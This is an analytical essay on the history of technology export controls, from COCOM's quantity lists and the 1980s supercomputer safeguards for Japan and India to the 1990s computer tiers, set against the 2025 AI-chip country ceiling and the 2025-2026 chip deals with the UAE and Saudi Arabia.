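The United States attached quotas and conditions to technology exports long before AI chips existed. In the 1950s, it and its allies agreed on how much of certain goods they would sell to the Soviet bloc. In the 1980s, it began selling supercomputers to countries outside its alliances on terms that governed who could use them. The quotas resemble the 2025 country ceiling, and the supercomputer terms resemble BIS's conditions for validated companies.

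### Three lists for trade with the Soviet bloc

In late 1949 the United States, Britain, France and several other Western governments agreed to coordinate their exports to Communist countries. From early 1950 their officials met in Paris as the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM. By 1955 it had 15 members, including West Germany, Japan and Turkey. No treaty bound them, and each government issued its own licences. Decisions had to be unanimous, and the committee could not punish a member that ignored them. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of a 1979 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, attributes the allies' early cooperation to American aid. The United States gave Western Europe about $6.3 billion in 1949, more than three times the value of the region's trade with Eastern Europe.

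COCOM kept separate lists for weapons and nuclear materials. It divided industrial goods with possible military uses into three more:

- **List I (embargo).** Members would not sell these goods to the bloc unless all the others agreed to an exception.
- **List II (limited quantities).** Members could sell up to a set amount, measured in units or in money, and needed an exception for more.
- **List III (surveillance).** Members could sell these goods, but the exporting government had to watch how the buyer used them and report the sale to COCOM.

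COCOM's three lists divided up the many goods it controlled for one group of countries, whereas the three groups BIS created in 2025 divided up the countries that could receive chips. List II was the counterpart of the middle group, since both limited quantities. But it restricted exports to an adversary, while most countries under the 2025 ceiling were neutral or friendly.

### Setting and sharing the quantities

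COCOM members bargained over export limits. In July 1954 they were considering a plan to limit sales of merchant ships to 150,000 tons and their speed to 15 knots. According to the State Department's telegram *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in France* (1954), Britain backed the plan but thought agreement might require 200,000 tons and 16 knots. Like the chip rules, the plan combined a total quantity with a limit on performance. Almost a year later, American officials still counted ships among the items in dispute.

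After agreeing on the size of a quota, members had to decide who could use it. Sir David Eccles, the British trade minister, said in Hansard (1957), the record of parliamentary debates, that some of the new quotas for China would probably be global, with all members drawing on the same total. COCOM would divide the rest among the exporting countries, with some room for adjustment. It also set short-term quotas for individual items. The memo *IL II Quotas for Communist China* (1957), from the American foreign aid agency ICA, records a September ruling on two items for August to December, so the period had begun before exporters knew the limit.

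American officials sometimes considered giving each quota to a single country, chosen by its past production and exports. That would have stopped members from competing for Soviet orders. According to a study circulated with the CIA's *Comments on CFEP Staff Study #7* (1955), they always dropped the idea early because it would have made Western economies more rigid and some countries too dependent on imports from the bloc.

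BIS did not have this problem in 2025, because it could set one total for each country without asking another government. Competition was now among buyers rather than sellers.

### Why the middle list shrank

COCOM cut all three lists in August 1954, the middle one most. The approximate figures come from *The Consultative Group* (1955), a study by officials in the CFEP Drafting Group, which was reviewing American policy on trade with the bloc.

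| List | Items before | Items after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embargo | 260 | 170 | 35% |
| Limited quantities | 90 | 20 | 78% |
| Surveillance | 100 | 60 | 40% |

CoCom members had drawn up the embargo lists when war seemed close. By 1954 they expected a long period of tension, and European members had surplus factory goods to sell. Members also thought they could enforce a shorter list more effectively. In return for accepting shorter lists, the United States got tighter enforcement, including certificates to stop traders from sending embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc through another member's ports.

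The middle list had been useful for compromise. After a meeting in April 1954, the American representative, Hughes, reported that several members wanted to keep quantitative controls (Hughes 1954, *United States Special Representative in Europe (Hughes) to the Department of State*). He expected a shorter list but welcomed the principle, which allowed some restriction on important goods that the allies would not embargo. The list could last only while both sides wanted a compromise. By 1955 the bloc's trade with Western Europe was worth more than American aid, and the allies had less reason to accommodate Washington.

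Quotas were also hard to administer, because nobody could know how much of a quota remained unless every exporting country reported its sales. West Germany ignored the quotas when it sent goods on the middle list to East Germany, and it gave COCOM no figures for strategic goods, arguing that trade between two parts of Germany was not foreign trade. Switzerland, which was not a member, told the United States in early 1955 that it would hold its exports to a "normal" level based on past trade.

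The British complained that they were losing business. In a debate recorded in Hansard's *East-West Trade* (1958), a Labour MP pointed out that West Germany had sold the bloc $38 million of iron and steel goods in 1956, while Britain had sold $0.3 million. The MP objected that Britain refused to sell listed goods that buyers could easily get elsewhere, including some that Communist countries now exported themselves. The lists may not have caused the gap, since West Germany had other advantages in Eastern Europe, but the gap explains why British support was weakening.

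It is uncertain when the middle list ended. In March 1958 an MP said the British list had 35 categories, and the minister did not dispute it (Hansard, 1958). That is more than the 20 or so items of 1954, although the two counts may group goods differently. In July 1958, members agreed to relax the embargo list. According to the CIA's *Trade Controls Branch Monthly Report for July 1958* (1958), American officials had 142 disputed or pending items to deal with at the end of the negotiations and picked out 32 as suitable for a "watch list". That suggests they wanted a lighter control than quotas. But in 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment still described List II as part of the system.

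By then most of the argument was about exceptions to the embargo. The value of the exceptions COCOM approved rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. The United States, which had the strictest national rules, submitted about half of the requests, many of them for computers. An exception let a member sell a limited amount without first agreeing a total for all members, but any member could block a sale by objecting. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, other members opposed an American proposal on three kinds of electronic equipment in 1959 because they expected the United States to object to most requests.

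COCOM mostly stopped checking goods once they had crossed the border. From 1951 an importer in a member country had to promise its government not to re-export listed goods without permission, and the government later certified that the goods had arrived. About 80,000 tons of embargoed copper still reached the bloc that year, according to the CFEP Drafting Group's *U.S. Policies on Enforcement of Controls* (1955). Governments later began sending copies of the certificates directly to each other, which seems to have largely stopped forgery. Officials had little further interest in copper wire once they knew which country had it, but with a supercomputer they also had to worry about who was using it.

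### The understanding with Japan

In 1985 there were 109 American-made supercomputers outside the US Defense Department, 44 of them abroad. The figures come from the State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), a set of secret papers it has since partly declassified. Officials worried that Soviet-bloc scientists could use supercomputers without owning one, and so design nuclear weapons or track submarines. Scientists from countries under COCOM restrictions had already received hundreds of hours on supercomputers in the United States.

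In March 1984 senior American officials decided to approach Japan, the only other country that made supercomputers. They saw no point in guarding American machines if a Soviet scientist could run the same program on a Japanese one. Japan agreed to sell supercomputers abroad only with a clause that denied access to nationals of the restricted countries. West Germany joined the arrangement, and the governments kept its existence secret.

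Japan also applied the rule at home, and by August 1985 it had refused about three dozen visas. The United States had no equivalent rule and was embarrassed about it. Its officials considered three options for universities and private owners: refusing all access, allowing exceptions, or letting computer centres screen programs from restricted countries and run them for the scientists. The State Department warned that easy indirect access in America would make it impossible to keep demanding full restrictions abroad. Officials put off the decision until they had consulted universities.

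The proposed safeguards for non-government computer centres were simple. Owners would secure the computer, its software and its terminals, give every user a password, and limit what each user could access. A stricter draft for government machines added monitoring of use and a ban on direct links to networks with subscribers from restricted countries. The National Science Foundation objected that there were far too many remote terminals to secure. BIS left a similar gap for remote users in its 2023 chip rules.

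The United States and Japan announced a public version of their controls in June 1991. It covered computers capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supercomputer Export Curbs Planned*. Buyers in countries of concern, such as those outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, had to accept strict safeguards against misuse, and the two governments would consult before each sale there. The White House hoped to bring in European countries whose companies were starting to make supercomputers. The two suppliers controlled the number of machines by deciding on each sale separately, without a quota.

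### The Cray for India

India wanted at least two supercomputers to forecast the monsoon. A supercomputer using satellite data could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while weaker machines took more than 150. American officials feared that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier, or that India, which had already tested a nuclear device, would use the computers for military work against Pakistan.

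After a year of deadlock, American and Indian negotiators reached a tentative agreement on safeguards in December 1986. Its terms were secret, but the Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported a widespread belief that Washington had dropped its demands that Americans operate the computer and be free to inspect it without notice. India considered both demands an infringement of its sovereignty. The two sides still disagreed about which machine India would get. N. Seshagiri, who ran computer development for the Indian government, said India would not accept older technology that Americans were throwing in the "garbage pit".

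India also had some leverage because it could buy from Japan instead. The United States and Japan had agreed in November on ground rules for competing for the sale, but within weeks US officials were complaining that the Japanese were not following them. Such agreements are fragile when one supplier can win a large order by offering easier terms.

India asked for a two-processor Cray X-MP/24 but in October 1987 accepted a one-processor X-MP/14 for $20 million. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reported that the American ambassador and India's foreign secretary signed two agreements, one for this sale and one setting guidelines for future computer exports. Cray had previously sold that model only to Western allies and the Arabian-American Oil Company. India's weather forecasting centre, NCMRWF, dedicated the machine in New Delhi on 25 March 1989.

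The United States barred India from using the Cray for nuclear or space research. Martin and Raghuram (1996), in *Fray over Cray*, add that the computer was under direct American security until 1994. This is hard to reconcile with the concessions reported in 1986. Washington may have revived its demands before the final agreement, or settled for guarding the computer without operating it.

The limits on access were enforced. According to an article reproduced in *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021), Cray officials cited Indian press reports that aeronautical engineers had been refused time on the weather service's computer. The Indian newspapers treated the refusal as American highhandedness, while Cray treated it as proof that the safeguards worked, and both could be right. The case is good evidence that the guards could turn away people who asked openly, but weaker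 evidence that they would have noticed a weapons calculation disguised as weather research.

Indian laboratories also built their own machines. Martin and Raghuram link this work at the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, the country's main nuclear laboratory, to the ban on using the Cray. The National Aerospace Laboratory in Bangalore built a computer called Flosolver, and in 1994 the government asked it for a version as a standby for the Cray. The head of the team promised the same computing power for 5 million rupees, compared with 200 million for the Cray, according to Down To Earth's *Superdoopercomputer at cutprice* (1994). C-DAC, a government computing centre, built more than 30 of its Param supercomputers within about a decade and exported some to Russia, Germany and Canada, according to DQ Week's *The Supercomputer Commodity*.

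The restrictions probably sped this up, but they were not the only cause. By 1994 the Cray's design was more than ten years old, and engineers outside India were also replacing such machines with large numbers of cheap processors working together. India could import the processors and do the rest itself. This would have been much harder in 2025, because BIS was restricting the processors and India would have had to make its own advanced chips.

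### Comparing the arrangements with 2025

| | COCOM's List II | Supercomputer safeguards | 2025 country ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the number? | Members, by unanimous agreement | No fixed number; governments decided on each sale | The United States alone |
| Had other suppliers agreed? | Most Western ones, with gaps such as Swiss and inter-German trade | Japan and West Germany | No, though US rules covered most advanced chips made abroad |
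| How did officials check use? | Barely; they mainly followed shipments | Limits on access, and reportedly American security at the Indian site | Licence terms; audits and possible inspections for validated companies |
| Where else could a buyer go? | Other exporters, or factories in the bloc | Japan, or less powerful machines | Smugglers, cloud companies or a small supply of Chinese chips |

BIS set the 2025 ceiling alone, which spared it months of negotiation but meant that no other government had promised to defend it. Japan's consent in the 1980s gave Washington a partner that refused visas and, at least in principle, would not undercut US controls. The 2025 ceiling instead depended on American companies' technical lead and on continued US support.

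One weakness of supplier agreements was that the suppliers could disagree about how strict to be. *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers*, an opinion article from the Wisconsin Project, a group that tracks weapons proliferation, quotes a State Department memo proposing to end the accord unless Japan agreed to an "acceptable" level of control.

### From one computer to 50,000 chips

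A country that received one Cray could hardly hide the machine's disappearance, because it weighed several tons, filled part of a room, and was at an address known to the officials who had approved it. A country at its 2025 ceiling might have 50,000 H100s, usually in servers of eight, or 6,250 servers in all. If a smuggler removed 1% of them, the rest would keep running and few visitors would notice.

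Inspectors could deal with this by sampling. If they had a full list of serial numbers and checked 100 servers at random, they would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one of the missing ones. Checking 300 would raise the chance to about 95%. They would also have to check that nobody had put a fake chip in a real server or moved servers between sites during the inspection. Still, counting tens of thousands of chips is manageable if most are in a few large buildings.

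Monitoring how people use the chips is still the harder part. The Cray in New Delhi had one owner and one main purpose, so a visiting aeronautical engineer stood out in a way that no single customer of a large cloud company would. American officials were already arguing about shared machines when Cray wanted to sell Israel a supercomputer for use over an open university network. Cray thought weapons designers would not risk exposing their data on it. One official who opposed the sale replied that "safeguards are impossible with such wide access", according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*.

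The Energy Department voted for that sale of a Cray and against several smaller computers, reasoning that scientists working secretly on a bomb would be more likely to be caught using a large shared machine than a small one of their own. BIS did roughly the opposite in 2025, when it put its heaviest conditions on large data centres and exempted small orders.

The United States could limit India's largest calculations by selling it one processor instead of two, but AI chips are easier to combine. A developer who cannot get 10,000 of them can train the same model on 5,000 in about twice the time. Guards like those reportedly posted in New Delhi could watch the largest data centres but would not see small chip orders.

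## Country tiers for powerful computers from 1996

The Cold War safeguards suited a market where a few companies sold a small number of supercomputers. By the mid-1990s, manufacturers were building very fast machines from ordinary processors and selling far more of them. In October 1995, President Bill Clinton announced a looser system, which took effect in January 1996. Officials sorted every country into one of four tiers. For each tier, they set the computing power above which companies needed a licence to export a machine. They did not limit the number of computers a country could buy.

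### Four tiers and two kinds of buyer

The Bureau of Export Administration (renamed BIS in 2002) set out the details in *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996). It measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a score that manufacturers calculated from a machine's design rather than from speed tests. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip scored 408 MTOPS, so the threshold for military buyers in Tier 3 was about five times that computer's score.

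| Tier | Countries | Licence required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including most of Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Mexico and Turkey | None |
| 2 | 106, including South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Brazil, Poland and South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and Saudi Arabia | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military and weapons-related buyers, above 7,000 for everyone else |
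| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria | Nearly all computers, with applications generally refused |

An exporter could therefore ship a 5,000-MTOPS computer to a hospital in Shanghai without a licence, but needed one to ship the same machine to a Chinese army unit. The exporter had to work out which kind of buyer it had. Officials reviewed licence applications for military and weapons-related buyers in Tier 3 case by case and generally approved the others.

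Officials assigned countries to tiers using six criteria, including weapons programmes, the quality of a country's own export controls and its relations with the United States. The 1996 rule contains at least one error, listing Laos in both Tier 2 and Tier 3.

The bureau could also attach conditions to a licence, chosen from a list of 36. A buyer might have to post guards, inspect usage logs every day, limit monthly processor time and pay an independent consultant to audit the site every quarter. A university might have to set up a panel to review each research project. But officials told GAO in 1998 that they no longer reviewed computer logs, had made no short-notice visits and considered monitoring compliance the exporter's responsibility.

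The Commerce Department approved 395 licences for powerful computers in fiscal year 1995 and only 42 in 1997, while recorded exports rose from 301 machines to 3,330. The new rules were probably not the only cause of the rise in exports, since more models were passing 2,000 MTOPS as computers got faster. Tier 1 received 72% of the machines exported between January 1996 and September 1997, and Tier 3 received less than 6%.

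GAO added up the computing power that each country had bought in that time, which came to about 2.6 million MTOPS for Germany, for example, and 239,000 for China. Officials would have needed such totals to enforce a national ceiling, but in the 1990s they used them only for reporting. All 3,967 exported machines together came to about 15 million MTOPS, while a single H100, at 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, would score roughly 67 million.

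### Computers at Russian nuclear laboratories

American companies soon sold computers without licences to Russian nuclear-weapons laboratories and to a military buyer in China. One Russian laboratory received 17. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations of export law and received the maximum fine, $8.5 million.

The weakness was that the government relied on companies to check the buyers they wanted to sell to. Some officials and people in the industry told GAO that companies could not reliably distinguish civilian from military buyers in some countries, particularly China, because only the US government had some of the necessary information. The thresholds were not at fault, because a nuclear-weapons laboratory needed a licence for anything above 2,000 MTOPS.

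Companies' own records were also incomplete. They had to record the final user of every computer above 2,000 MTOPS, but one named its distributors instead and gave the purpose of several sales as "resale". Another sold computers to foreign firms, which then resold them to unknown users.

### Notices before a sale and visits after delivery

An act of Congress from November 1997 required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country (Federal Register, 1998). Officials had ten days to respond, and an objection from any reviewing agency triggered a licence requirement. The law also required the department to check every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after it arrived in a Tier 3 country.

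The notices helped officials stop some doubtful sales. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) records 938 notices between February 1998 and March 1999. Officials let 828 sales go ahead, required a licence for 101 and returned nine notices as incomplete. Of the 101 licence applications, they approved 16, refused six and returned 79 without a decision, which in effect blocked the sales. Nine of the objections concerned buyers that had already received a powerful computer without a licence before Congress introduced the notices.

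Many of the objections concerned Chinese telecommunications companies, which officials thought had close ties to the army. The State Department also objected to two sales to Chinese public security agencies, partly on human-rights grounds. The Commerce Department disputed whether human rights were a valid reason to object, because the guidance for reviewers mentioned only military and weapons risks. BIS avoided this dispute in 2025 by including human rights in its conditions for validated companies.

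The checks after delivery went less well. In the first year, officials visited 104 of the 390 computers that the law covered.

| Country | Computers exported | Computers checked | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 1% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| Other Tier 3 countries | 55 | 20 | 36% |
| **Total** | **390** | **104** | **27%** |

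China accounted for almost two-thirds of the missing checks. It refused all visits until June 1998, when it agreed to allow them under certain conditions. The Commerce Department found that 82 later shipments did not qualify for visits because the exporters had not obtained a Chinese certificate naming the user. American regulations did not require that certificate until 1999.

Commerce reported that all 104 completed checks were favourable, but in one that was still open, its inspectors found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military buyer. Even a completed visit established only that the computer was where it should be. Officials from the US nuclear-weapons laboratories told GAO that an owner could easily hide what a computer was doing, and that the inspectors had no computer training. Experts could have examined the data inside the computer, but this would have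 been expensive and intrusive.

The Commerce Department complained that the visits took staff away from other investigations and would become impossible as computers got cheaper and faster. When GAO asked for evidence, the department could not name a case that had suffered or estimate when the visits would become unmanageable. But the general worry was reasonable, because with the threshold fixed at 2,000 MTOPS, inspectors would eventually have been visiting ordinary office computers.

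### Thresholds that kept rising

The executive branch avoided that outcome by raising the thresholds. The Bureau of Export Administration made the first increase after 1996 in its *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999). It raised the limits again in March 2000, later that year in *Revisions to License Exception CTP*, and in a 2001 rule. President George W. Bush announced another increase in January 2002, and BIS changed the performance measure itself in 2006.

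| Year | Tier 2 | Tier 3, civilian buyers | Tier 3, military buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 | 2,000 (6,500 from January 2000) |
| March 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 | 6,500 (12,500 from August) |
| October 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | No limit (merged with Tier 1) | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | No limit | 190,000 | 190,000 |
| 2006 | No limit | 0.75 weighted teraflops | 0.75 weighted teraflops |

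Figures up to 2002 are in MTOPS. From 1996 to 2002, the limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 rose 27-fold and the limit for military buyers rose 95-fold.

In October 2000 the bureau stopped setting different thresholds for civilian and military buyers. It had set them apart because it judged that computers with four processors were easier to obtain or assemble than those with eight, and it no longer believed this. A Chinese army unit could now buy the same computer as a Chinese bank without a licence, up to 28,000 MTOPS, although buyers involved with missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons still needed one. Exporters also had to do less guessing about which buyers were military.

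Congress had slowed the process slightly. The president had to send it a report justifying each change for Tier 3, and a new threshold for advance notices could take effect only 180 days after the report. In 2001, officials ended the notices for most sales by raising that threshold along with the licence limit.

### Where the numbers came from

In 1995 the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned a study from Stanford University. The researchers concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control and that those of up to 7,000 would be by 1997. Officials used these findings to set the thresholds for each tier.

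GAO found little evidence behind the thresholds. The researchers had argued that controlling weaker machines would cost too much, but they had not estimated the cost. They suggested that a model becomes hard to track once its maker has sold between 200 and several thousand units, a range too wide to yield a threshold. They were also assigned to assess how countries such as China might use the computers for military purposes, but did not do so because the government did not systematically collect the necessary data. No agency did its own threat analysis instead. Officials also could not explain why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers when, according to their own study, anything below 4,000 was uncontrollable.

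The Energy Department did not finish a study of the nuclear risks until June 1998, two and a half years after the rule took effect. The department concluded that powerful computers would help China's weapons programme most, especially if a treaty banned nuclear tests. India and Pakistan might now make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, because their tests in May 1998 had given them data. A country designing its first simple bomb could manage with personal computers. How dangerous a computer was therefore depended heavily on what else the buyer had, which a single threshold for 50 countries could not reflect.

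GAO and the Commerce Department also disagreed about what makes a computer uncontrollable. GAO looked for foreign manufacturers willing to sell comparable machines to Tier 3 without restrictions and found very few. Commerce called this test a Cold War idea and argued that American computers were so numerous that some would reach any determined buyer. Commerce was right that the early thresholds could not last, because by August 2000 a single mass-market processor scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, more than the 1996 limit for an entire computer sold to a military user. But nobody had shown that 7,000 MTOPS was the right limit for 1996, and officials did not justify the later limits much better.

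Officials set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS in 2000 largely because companies expected to sell an eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 MTOPS early in 2001. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the president's report to Congress mentioned only 22 of the 172 known military uses for computers up to that level. GAO called a later decision to raise the limit "analytically weak". The government had justified that increase by predicting that computers with 32 of Intel's Itanium chips would be widely available, but only one of ten companies GAO surveyed had such a system, according to IT World Canada.

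### Clusters of small computers

By 2000 the bigger problem was that buyers could link small computers into a cluster. Engineers had used readily available parts to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the Tier 3 limit at the time. Linking the machines added only 10 to 30% to their cost, and universities around the world taught the necessary programming. A research centre in India had such a cluster. Lawrence Livermore, a US weapons laboratory, warned that ignoring clusters gave officials "a false sense of security".

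Companies could adjust an order to fit the rules even when nobody planned to build a cluster. In 1998 and 1999, some withdrew licence applications for Tier 3 countries and sold the buyers computers below 2,000 MTOPS instead. Unless the exporter knew what the buyer intended, little prevented the buyer from ordering several of these computers and linking them.

Clusters were imperfect substitutes for purpose-built parallel machines. Livermore found that they delivered at most about a third of the best machines' performance. Staff at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said clusters were harder to run than to build, because operators had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software would do automatically. Some calculations do not divide into parts that many computers can work on at once, so controls on the largest single machines could still have had some effect. GAO nevertheless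 concluded that the system as a whole was ineffective.

GAO collected 12 ideas for improving the controls. Officials could count processors instead of MTOPS, judge a computer by the most powerful configuration its owner could upgrade it to, or require licences only for machines on a published list of the world's 500 fastest. They could also fit computers with remote monitors, as some people now propose for AI chips, but experts warned that owners might tamper with them. Most of the ideas did not address clustering. One that did was to raise the limit to the performance a cluster could achieve. The January 2001 limit of 85,000 MTOPS was slightly above that of the most powerful known cluster.

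### The new measure of 2006

Experts in government and industry had also lost confidence in MTOPS. The score depended mainly on a processor's clock speed and ignored how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory or exchange it with other processors. A group of specialists had found in 1997 that a machine's real performance could differ from its score by a factor of two, and they expected the gap to grow.

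In 2006 BIS replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", measured in weighted teraflops. A teraflop is a trillion calculations per second, and the measure counts only calculations on numbers of at least 64 bits. BIS multiplied the total by 0.9 for vector processors, the specialised kind in traditional supercomputers, and by 0.3 for all others. A vector machine reached the 0.75 limit at about 0.83 teraflops, while one with ordinary processors reached it at 2.5. BIS was concentrating on the machines that were hardest for buyers to replace with a cluster.

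The 2006 measure counts only operations on 64-bit numbers. This was sensible for weapons simulations, which need precise numbers, but it overlooked most of what makes an AI chip valuable. An H100 can perform about 30 times as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 64-bit ones. TPP accounts for the shorter numbers, but like MTOPS it measures only theoretical peak performance.

### What changed in 2025

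The 2025 framework addressed clustering by counting a country's total computing power against a ceiling set by BIS. 10,000 licensed H100s used the same amount of that ceiling whether they were in one building or a hundred. A limit on the power of each chip would have done little to stop a buyer from ordering more chips.

A buyer could still get around the quotas by linking thousands of H20s, which were below the control threshold and did not count towards them. BIS would also have had to keep revising that threshold as ordinary chips improved, as its predecessor did with MTOPS. Small orders were exempt too, although BIS limited how much each customer could buy in a year, a limit the 1996 rules did not have.

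Errors in the performance measure also matter more when the limit is a national total. In the 1990s, a misleading score mattered mainly for computers close to a threshold. Under a national ceiling, if a new generation of chips did half as much useful work as its TPP indicated, every country that bought it would get half the computing power BIS had meant to allow.

A single visit to a large data centre can cover thousands of chips, which would have made checks easier. But 104 checks, as in the 1990s, would have been too few to cover one site in each of the roughly 150 middle-group countries. BIS passed much of the cost of checking to validated companies. For chips sold under ordinary licences, it would have needed its own inspectors or special conditions in each licence. Governments could still have refused to let inspectors in, as China had.

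Both systems also caused arguments about where countries belonged. Officials put Israel in Tier 3 with China. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of the Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Items Revisions* (2002) still lists Latvia in that tier, although Lithuania had reached Tier 1. Poland moved up to Tier 1 in 1999, the year it joined NATO, but in 2025 BIS placed it in the middle group, along with Switzerland and Portugal, which had been in Tier 1 from the start. South Korea and Taiwan, which had started in Tier 2, were among the 18 favoured allies.

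A country's tier mattered less in the 1990s than under the 2025 framework. A Polish university that wanted a 15,000-MTOPS computer in 1996 had to wait while the exporter applied for a licence, which officials generally granted. Officials could also move a country to a more favourable tier, and did so several times before abolishing Tier 2. Under the 2025 framework, a large order from the same university would have faced a policy of denial once other Polish buyers had used up the country's ceiling, and BIS had no procedure for moving Poland into the favoured group.

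## Negotiated chip volumes for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

In July 2026 BIS wrote a rule that gave the United Arab Emirates, a middle-group country, terms close to an ally's. The US and UAE governments had spent more than two years working toward those terms, and one of the first agreements in that process was between two companies.

### Microsoft's assurances about G42

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, the Emirati AI company that gave up its Chinese shareholdings and Huawei equipment to get American chips. According to Microsoft (2024), the deal gave it a minority stake and its president, Brad Smith, a seat on G42's board. G42 agreed to move its data platform to Microsoft's cloud.

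The security terms are in an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", which, despite its name, is between Microsoft and G42. The companies drew it up in consultation with both governments. Microsoft calls it binding, and both companies committed to follow American and international rules on trade, security and responsible AI. They have not published the text, so outsiders cannot tell what would count as a breach or what the US government could do about one.

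Lim (2024) reported in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment* that the White House liked the investment because it got Huawei out of G42. Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42* described Smith's seat on G42's board as further assurance that the company would stay within American limits on dealings with China. A director can learn things that a yearly audit would miss. But Microsoft also wanted G42 to prosper, as a customer and as an investment, which makes it a less than ideal monitor of G42's compliance.

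Microsoft also needed licences for its own data centres in the Emirates. It obtained some under the Biden administration, which it credits to its work on the cybersecurity and national-security conditions. These licences let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips there. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992, so this was about 6,800 H100 equivalents, a small fraction of one country's ceiling.

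### The Emirati arrangement of May 2025

On 15 May 2025, two days after BIS announced that it would not enforce the 2025 framework, President Trump and the Emirati president unveiled plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build five gigawatts of data centre capacity on a ten-square-mile site, starting with one gigawatt, and American companies would help operate the data centres. The campus was based on a new framework between the two governments, the "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership".

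The Emirates promised "stringent measures to prevent diversion". The two governments would also work on ways to check who was using the chips, and would reserve the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. The announcement did not specify the number of chips.

The figure of 500,000 chips a year for the Emirates came from unnamed officials and other insiders. Reuters, in a report carried by Malay Mail (2025), cited two sources for a preliminary agreement to let the country import that many of Nvidia's most advanced chips annually from 2025, possibly until 2030. G42 would get 100,000 of them a year and American companies most of the rest. Bloomberg, in a report carried by Fortune (2025), said the agreement would run to 2027 and that the terms could still change. SemiAnalysis described the 500,000 as a guaranteed quota, which would oblige Washington to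 approve that many chips. The governments have not published a text that would show whether the figure is a guarantee or a maximum, which would let Washington approve fewer.

The phrase "most advanced" also doesn't specify a chip model. Half a million chips would have been ten times the old country ceiling if they were H100s, and about 38 times if they were GB300s, because half a million GB300s equal about 1.9 million H100s. Bloomberg put G42's share at 1 million to 1.5 million H100 equivalents over the life of the deal. That range is consistent with 100,000 GB300s a year for three years, or about 1.1 million H100 equivalents.

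Comparing the American companies' share with the country ceiling is slightly unfair, because those with validated status could have put chips in the Emirates without counting towards the ceiling. G42's share is better compared with the separate allowance for a validated company, which would have reached 320,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2027. G42's reported share was about three and a half times that allowance.

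The United States also wanted investment. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reports that the UAE committed to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over a decade, with the two sides matching each other's contributions dollar for dollar. This was a new kind of condition, since the doubling clause had not offered chips in return for investment.

### Saudi Arabia and Humain

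The Saudi arrangement began on the same trip. Saudi Arabia and the United States announced $600 billion of deals, and Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, agreed partnerships with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026* reports that the first Nvidia order was for 18,000 Blackwell chips and that the AMD deal was worth $10 billion. Humain planned to install the chips at sites in Riyadh and Dammam of up to 100 megawatts each.

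Humain's plans were much larger by November 2025, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington. Fortune (2025) reported an agreement with Amazon and Nvidia to place 150,000 chips in Riyadh, and another to build a 500-megawatt data centre for Elon Musk's xAI. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) reported that Humain said it intended to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips in all. Humain still needed export licences to carry out these plans.

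### From announcements to licences

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued no licences for months after the May visit, and Microsoft was close to running out of computing power in the Emirates, Smith told Semafor (*Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*). Microsoft got its approval in September.

The press made that approval look bigger than it was. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2025) said Microsoft could ship more than 60,000 Nvidia chips, including GB300s, under "stringent" safeguards. But ARY News' *Microsoft to invest over $15 billion in UAE* reports that this meant the equivalent of 60,400 A100s. If Microsoft converted by TPP, about 5,000 GB300s would reach that total. Even counting its earlier chips, Microsoft would have had only about half of the old country ceiling.

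In October BIS issued further licences for chips that American companies would operate in the Emirates, but approved none for G42. TechInformed repeated Bloomberg's figure of several billion dollars and added that the approval followed an Emirati commitment to a "reciprocal investment amount". Tom's Hardware wrote of tens of billions, and its headline gave 500,000 chips, which was the maximum reported for a year under the May arrangement. BIS did not publish the number of chips it had licensed.

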